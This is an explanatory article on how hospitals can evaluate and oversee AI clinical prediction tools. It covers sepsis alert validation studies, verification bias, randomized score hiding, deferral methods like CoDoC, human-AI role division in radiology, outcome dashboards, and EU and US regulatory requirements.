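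An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, but that may be partly an artefact of timing. Patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, so many patients without sepsis probably had more time to reach a high score.

Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suspected that the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues later found only one study showing a possible improvement in outcomes with this model, Cull's before-and-after comparison.

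Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, and fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had acted. Its correct predictions typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

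But doctors at these hospitals could see the alerts. The study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help create the diagnosis that makes the alert count as correct. A patient who never gets them can't count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which is reassuring, though the alerts could have changed which patients were diagnosed without changing the total.

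Dutta and colleagues avoided the influence of alerts by running the second version at nine Massachusetts hospitals in 2024 without showing anyone the scores. Under the definition used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89. This did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. They report in their discussion that the model had no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the fall to 0.75. However, the precision of the scores rose in the lactate analysis, so that analysis may have covered a sicker group of patients, who are harder to rank.

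The second version therefore seems to detect some cases before doctors do, but its warnings may still come late. The median warning in Massachusetts came 3.4 hours before patients met the definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians about eight real cases, and they would have started antibiotics an average of 7 hours before patients met the definition.

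The newest evaluation, the June 2026 preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues), covered 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, again with hidden scores. The results depended heavily on the unit of analysis. Judged by each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. Judged by whether each score correctly predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The first method makes the scores look better because most patients without sepsis left within hours and had little time to set off a false alarm. The hospitals used a version without local training, which may explain why the second result is worse than elsewhere. Tuttle and colleagues did not test the scores against the start of treatment.

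### Hiding scores and randomizing alerts

Running a score silently before launch, as these hospitals did, keeps it from influencing care but can't show whether using it helps patients. A hospital can test that after launch by still hiding the score for a random sample of patients. In the earlier example with a 30% risk, it might hide the scores of 100 of the 1,000 patients. About 30% of those 100 would deteriorate, compared with 15% of the rest, so the hospital would learn that the score was still accurate and that acting on it reduced deterioration.

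About 15 of those 100 patients would deteriorate because their doctors did not see the score. Ansari and colleagues object to this on ethical grounds, and the objection becomes stronger once the score is part of standard care. The sample is also so small that the measured risk could easily be off by nine percentage points.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster randomized trial, in which only some clinicians see the score, as in EAGLE, and researchers compare the outcomes of all patients treated by each group. Such a trial can detect a harmful self-fulfilling forecast because it measures patients' outcomes rather than the forecast's accuracy.

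Sepsis trials have had mixed results. *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a trial in four children's emergency departments that switched on their alerts at different times. About 39% of children received early treatment whether or not the alert was visible, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* covers two trials in adults that found faster treatment. In one, with 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In the other, in Thailand, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. Both trials analysed only patients with sepsis, so if the alerts changed who got that diagnosis,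 the groups would no longer be fully comparable.

When a trial is impossible, researchers can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who should be almost equally ill. In one study of a general deterioration alert, patients just above the threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to need a step up in care than those just below it. Researchers can learn little from this method about patients with much higher scores, who may matter most.

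### Testing patients with low scores

The most direct way to correct verification bias is to test a random sample of unflagged patients. In the AI-ECG example, 80 of the 8,508 unflagged patients had a low ejection fraction. Scanning 1,000 of them at random would find about nine cases, which implies about 77 among all the unflagged patients. If the hospital also scanned every flagged patient, it would estimate the sensitivity at 61%, close to the true 60%.

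With only nine cases, however, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 45% to 77%. The hospital would also have done 1,000 scans on people with a risk below 1%, some of whom would need follow-up for incidental findings. Scanning more of the patients just below the threshold, and adjusting the calculation for that, would find more missed cases with the same number of scans.

For sepsis, physicians could instead review the records of a random sample of unflagged patients. This spares patients extra tests, but the records won't include culture results for patients who had no culture taken.

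### Adding back the events that treatment prevented

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the figures with an estimate of how well the treatment works. Suppose the 1,000 patients who scored 30% were the only ones flagged, and 150 of them deteriorated after treatment. The measured positive predictive value is 15%. If other research shows that the treatment lowers such patients' risk by 15 percentage points, and none of them would have been treated without the alert, then the treatment prevented 150 events. Adding these back gives 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, matching the score.

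Including treatment as another input to the model doesn't work as well. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment is associated with higher risk and predict more events for patients whom treatment has protected.

In simulations, the correction closely recovered the true sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. But it depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect. If the treatment actually lowered the risk by 5 points, the corrected figure should be 20%, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that its score was still accurate. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet work for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

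## Ways to oversee the whole chain from score to treatment

A hospital that can't fully trust its own accuracy figures can still control what happens at several points between an alert and treatment. But most measures that prevent needless care also cause some ill patients to be missed. Trials of AI alerts have mostly tested whether an alert helps and have seldom varied what comes after it, so much of the case for these measures is based on calculations.

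### A cheap test before an invasive one

In the clinic where 2% of patients have a low ejection fraction, the software flags 154 of every 1,000 patients, and 17 of those flagged have the condition. Suppose the clinic first gives flagged patients a blood test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and scans only those who test positive. It then does about 56 echocardiograms instead of 154 and finds 15 cases instead of 17. The clinic avoids roughly 50 needless scans for each extra case it misses.

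This calculation assumes that the blood test and the software make independent errors, which is plausible because the blood test measures something an ECG doesn't. A second algorithm reading the same ECG would be cheaper still, but it would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

Many tuberculosis clinics already use a chest X-ray to decide who needs an Xpert test, which looks for the bacterium's genes in sputum. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, who had both tests. Relying on the radiologists' X-ray readings alone would have spared 62% of the people without tuberculosis an Xpert test, but it would have missed 11% of those with the disease, who could have gone on infecting others.

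### Separate thresholds for review, testing and treatment

Pauker and Kassirer set one threshold for testing and another for treating. A hospital can add a third, lower threshold for reviewing records. When a patient's score is above it, a clinician spends a few minutes reading the record before anyone contacts the patient. The clinician can exclude patients who had a scan last month or are too ill to benefit from one.

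Radiologists reviewed the safety-net alerts in the German study PRAIM in much the same way, and about three-quarters of the alerts did not lead to a recall. The number of cancers missed as a result is still unknown.

Before letting a score trigger treatment directly, a hospital should check what share of the patients with the highest scores have the disease. If even these patients' risk is too low to justify treatment without a test, every alert should lead to a test or a review. A high score can be misleading, as it could be with the liver software in DULCE.

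### No more alerts than the clinic can follow up

Suppose a hospital can fit in 20 extra echocardiograms a week, but its AI alerts lead to orders for 30 a week. After six months, 260 people are waiting, and a new patient waits 13 weeks. If everyone shares one queue, the delay also affects breathless patients whose doctors ordered a scan without AI.

The hospital could raise the threshold until the alerts lead to only 20 orders. If one in 20 of the dropped alerts was correct, it would miss one case every two weeks. That may be better than delaying everyone, but the hospital should record the number of missed cases, because it is the best argument for hiring another sonographer.

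A clinic that sets its threshold by capacity still needs to weigh harms and benefits. Even with free slots, it shouldn't lower the threshold to include patients for whom a scan would do more harm than good.

### Next steps and stopping rules

An alert can name the next step. Doctors are probably more likely to act on a finding that comes with a recommendation, as the LOOP trial suggested.

A stopping rule specifies which result ends the chain. Clinicians can choose that result by applying the testing threshold again after each test. In the same clinic, a flagged patient has an 11% chance of a low ejection fraction. If a follow-up test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is negative, the chance falls to about 1.4%. If the next test is worth doing only when the chance is above 2%, testing can stop there.

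About one in 70 of the patients who stop at that point will still have the condition, so the rule should list what would reopen the case, such as new breathlessness. It should also cover common incidental findings, for example by giving how wide an aorta must be before anyone orders another scan. Otherwise, doctors who know of no guideline have to choose their own stopping point.

Stopping rules should save the most tests where cascades are long. None of the AI trials described above compared alerts with and without such a rule.

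### Recording a decision not to act

A hospital could avoid repeated emails like EAGLE's by giving clinicians a short menu of reasons for not acting: the condition is already known, a recent scan was normal, the patient declined, the result wouldn't change treatment, or the clinician doubts the alert. One click on a reason should close the alert and stop the reminders. The recorded reason could also help a doctor explain the decision in court.

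These records can reveal changes that accuracy figures don't show. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting lung clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

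The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned the software's strengths, that the software had improved, or that busier radiologists had stopped checking its results. Stable mortality is mildly reassuring, but it would not reveal a rise in needless treatment with blood thinners. A hospital could investigate by asking experts to reread a random sample of the accepted and rejected results.

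Making alerts easy to dismiss also makes it easier for clinicians to dismiss correct ones. Clinicians in a hurry may pick the first reason listed for dismissing an alert, so the hospital also needs to follow up some of the patients whose alerts were dismissed.

### Letting the software decide some cases

All the measures described so far leave a clinician in charge of every flagged patient. With deferral, the software decides some cases alone and passes the rest to people, usually based on its confidence in each case.

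CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues developed mainly at Google and DeepMind, learns which cases to pass to a clinician. It needs past cases that include the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the correct diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinician are right at each score. A setting determines how much weight sensitivity gets relative to specificity. CoDoC then defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better by that weighting, and uses the AI's answer elsewhere. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because a small dataset may contain only a few ill patients at any one score.

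CoDoC doesn't change the diagnostic software, so hospitals could add it to products they can't modify. The software's score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability, because CoDoC learns from data what each value means.

The researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. When it passed uncertain cases to the usual two readers, recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, while the number of cancers found stayed about the same. The average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The AI alone would therefore have decided most cases, including some in which it missed a cancer.

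The tuberculosis results were more mixed. The table shows how well five commercial AI systems would have chosen people for an Xpert test in Dhaka, alone and with CoDoC passing some X-rays to a radiologist. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| System | Sensitivity, AI alone | Sensitivity, with CoDoC | Specificity, AI alone | Specificity, with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
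| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

For systems 1 to 3, CoDoC avoided some needless tests with very little loss of sensitivity. For systems 4 and 5, it gave no significant improvement over the AI alone. Specificity also rose, but sensitivity fell by a point or more, much as it would if someone raised the AI's threshold.

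Dvijotham and colleagues then tested whether any other rule based on confidence could have done better. They let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of the score and tuned it using the correct answers for the test cases. Even then, it barely improved on systems 4 and 5 alone. These systems were much better than the radiologists, so deferring to a radiologist presumably helped at few scores. A rule that also used symptoms or medical history might still find cases where a radiologist would do better.

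The paper counted sensitivity as no worse if it was no more than five percentage points below the comparison. The actual losses were smaller, but a hospital might not accept a rule that could miss five more of every 100 people with tuberculosis. All the results also come from simulations with old readings, and radiologists who knew they were getting only the difficult X-rays might read them differently.

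### Passing too many cases to people

Letting a person decide whenever there is any doubt can increase errors. In an invented example, an AI and a doctor each judge the same 100 cases.

| AI's confidence | Cases | AI's errors | Doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Medium | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 50 | 1 | 4 |

The AI alone makes 12 errors, and a doctor alone makes 13. If the AI refers the 20 low-confidence cases to the doctor, the total falls to 9. If it also refers the medium-confidence cases, the total is 10.

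*A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, reports this pattern in real data. The study used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 centres, with assessments from about 14 doctors for each case. Combining AI and doctors worked better than either alone, but performance fell once the doctors received too many cases. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the best combination improved a joint measure of missed cancers and false alarms by about 4% and needed 75% less of the doctors' time.

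The best split of cases between the AI and doctors depends on the hospital. At hospitals whose images the AI had not trained on, it lost its advantage over doctors, and the best split gave doctors more of the decisions. A threshold chosen at one hospital may therefore be wrong at another. Konuk and colleagues suggest that administrators could also adjust the threshold to the number of doctors available.

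They compared seven ways to build the AI. At familiar hospitals, temperature scaling had only the fifth-lowest calibration error, yet it gave the best results when combined with doctors. The differences were small and the test included only 278 patients, but calibration error was a poor guide to which AI would work best with doctors.

Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* against using confidence alone to decide when AI should defer to a clinician. AI models are often overconfident and have little information about the patient's history, and a mistake about cancer matters more than a mistake about a harmless polyp. The paper proposes assigning each case to AI alone, a clinician alone, or both together, based on confidence, the stakes, the patient's history and the known weaknesses of the software and of people.

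One proposal covers biopsies of the large bowel, 30–40% of which are normal. The software could report a normal result by itself when its confidence score was high, but every abnormal result would go to a pathologist, whatever the score. This should limit false alarms that lead to treatment, but no pathologist would review a cancer that the software called normal with high confidence, unless something in the patient's medical history sent the case to one.

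### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

The AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a broader argument for dividing the work in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. Radiologists who read a scan with AI's help don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves, so they ignore good advice and follow bad advice. Separate roles would avoid some of these decisions. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three versions:

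- AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

Rajpurkar considers the last version the most promising, according to Radiology Today. It resembles what Agarwal and colleagues recommended after their experiment with radiologists.

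The Swedish trial MASAI is evidence against strictly separating the AI's score from the radiologist's reading, because its radiologists did well while seeing the score. But the score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the trial supports dividing the work by risk while keeping a person involved in every case.

Other objections concern what radiologists do besides reading images. *AI and Radiology's Evolving Clinical Role* argues that advising other doctors is part of patient care and cannot be reduced to a simple transaction. The article also warns that faster imaging may increase demand, as it has before. More scans would mean more incidental findings, so even a system that made fewer errors per scan could lead to more follow-up overall.

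Using AI to recommend follow-up needs particular care because the software then influences every later step. It would lengthen cascades if it suggested another scan for each small abnormality, but could shorten them if it applied stopping rules consistently.

Evidence for separate roles is still limited. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) notes that most studies test algorithms in isolation rather than with radiologists at work. Rajpurkar and Topol themselves call for pilot programmes that measure downstream outcomes as well as accuracy.

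### What a hospital should count

Six counts would cover most of the chain. Each needs a comparison with similar patients whose alerts the hospital hid for a time.

| What to count | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Follow-up tests and visits per alert | Shows how long the cascades are |
| Confirmed findings, and how many of them are treatable | Separates correct alerts from useful ones |
| Invasive procedures | Carry most of the direct risk |
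| Complications of tests and treatment | Include harm from drugs, such as bleeding |
| Patient outcomes, such as deaths and hospital stays | Show whether finding the disease helped |
| Missed cases | Show the cost of higher thresholds and stopping rules |

The hospital should report these figures per 1,000 patients scored as well as per alert, because a higher threshold can make each alert look better while the programme finds fewer people who need help.

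### A perfectly calibrated programme that does harm

Suppose a hospital uses a hypothetical AI-ECG tool to look for narrowed heart arteries in people without symptoms. The tool scores 10,000 patients and flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. Suppose we also know exactly who has the disease, which a real hospital would not.

| Score | Patients | Have narrowed arteries |
|---|---|---|
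| 1% | 9,500 | 95 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 |
| 30% | 150 | 45 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 |

The model is perfectly calibrated at every score. Of the 500 patients it flags, 100 have the disease. Even its net benefit is positive at the 10% threshold, because each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive, so the 400 false positives offset only about 44 of the 100 true positives.

The rest of the dashboard compares these patients with 10,000 others whose alerts the hospital hid. The two groups have the same amount of disease.

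| Within two years | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans of the heart arteries | 520 | 120 | +400 |
| Diagnoses of narrowed arteries | 110 | 30 | +80 |
| Diagnoses for which treatment helps | 14 | 6 | +8 |
| Heart catheter procedures | 90 | 30 | +60 |
| Serious complications of tests and treatment | 9 | 3 | +6 |
| Heart attacks and heart deaths | 48 | 50 | −2 |
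| People with undiagnosed disease | 85 | 165 | −80 |

The programme prevents two heart attacks or deaths and causes six serious complications. If these outcomes are equally bad, the programme does net harm, even though it halves the number of undiagnosed people. Most of the 80 extra diagnoses are of narrowings that treatment doesn't help. The net benefit formula did not account for this because it gave every true positive the same value.

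The hospital could stop sending people with mild narrowings for a catheter procedure, or it could switch off the alerts. Improving the calibration can't help, since it is already perfect.

A single hospital would struggle to detect the problem. I have assumed that the table shows the true long-run rates, but with about 50 heart attacks and deaths in each group, chance alone would often shift the difference between the groups by about ten. Hospitals would have to pool their data, which they can do only if they all count the same things.

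### What EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

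These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for a list of stand-alone uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product safety law. The later date applies to medical devices, according to National Law Review. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Software that a private clinic buys today might therefore never have to comply with Article 14.

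A proposed EU reform could also remove medical devices from this part of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical device law and amend the Act's list of product laws. Germany's TÜV association, which represents testing and certification companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act. Negotiations were continuing in September 2026.

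Article 14 contains no specific provisions on follow-up tests or treatment. A regulator could read its stated aim of minimising risks to health as covering a harmful cascade, but its concrete requirements concern the system and its output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, the companies that supply AI, without adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. The Act's effect also depends on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A hospital could pass a checklist because its system has an override button, even if nobody uses it.

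In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which software counts as a medical device. The 29 January 2026 version replaced one issued three weeks earlier, and neither is legally binding. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes useful clarifications but no fundamental deregulation.

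Software that analyses an ECG tracing or a medical image counts as a medical device, and so does a sepsis alarm. Other software can fall outside the definition if it offers health professionals options based on ordinary medical information and lets them check the reasons for each option. It also must not be intended for urgent decisions, because people short of time are more likely to accept a suggestion without checking it.

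The guidance doesn't cover downstream care either, and it treats parts of the chain differently. An AI-ECG that raises an alert counts as a device, but a separate program that reads the resulting report and lists possible follow-up tests may not, even though it could lead to more care than the alert. Software that warns a doctor about a redundant test can also fall outside the device definition, which gives hospitals a fairly easy way to start shortening cascades.
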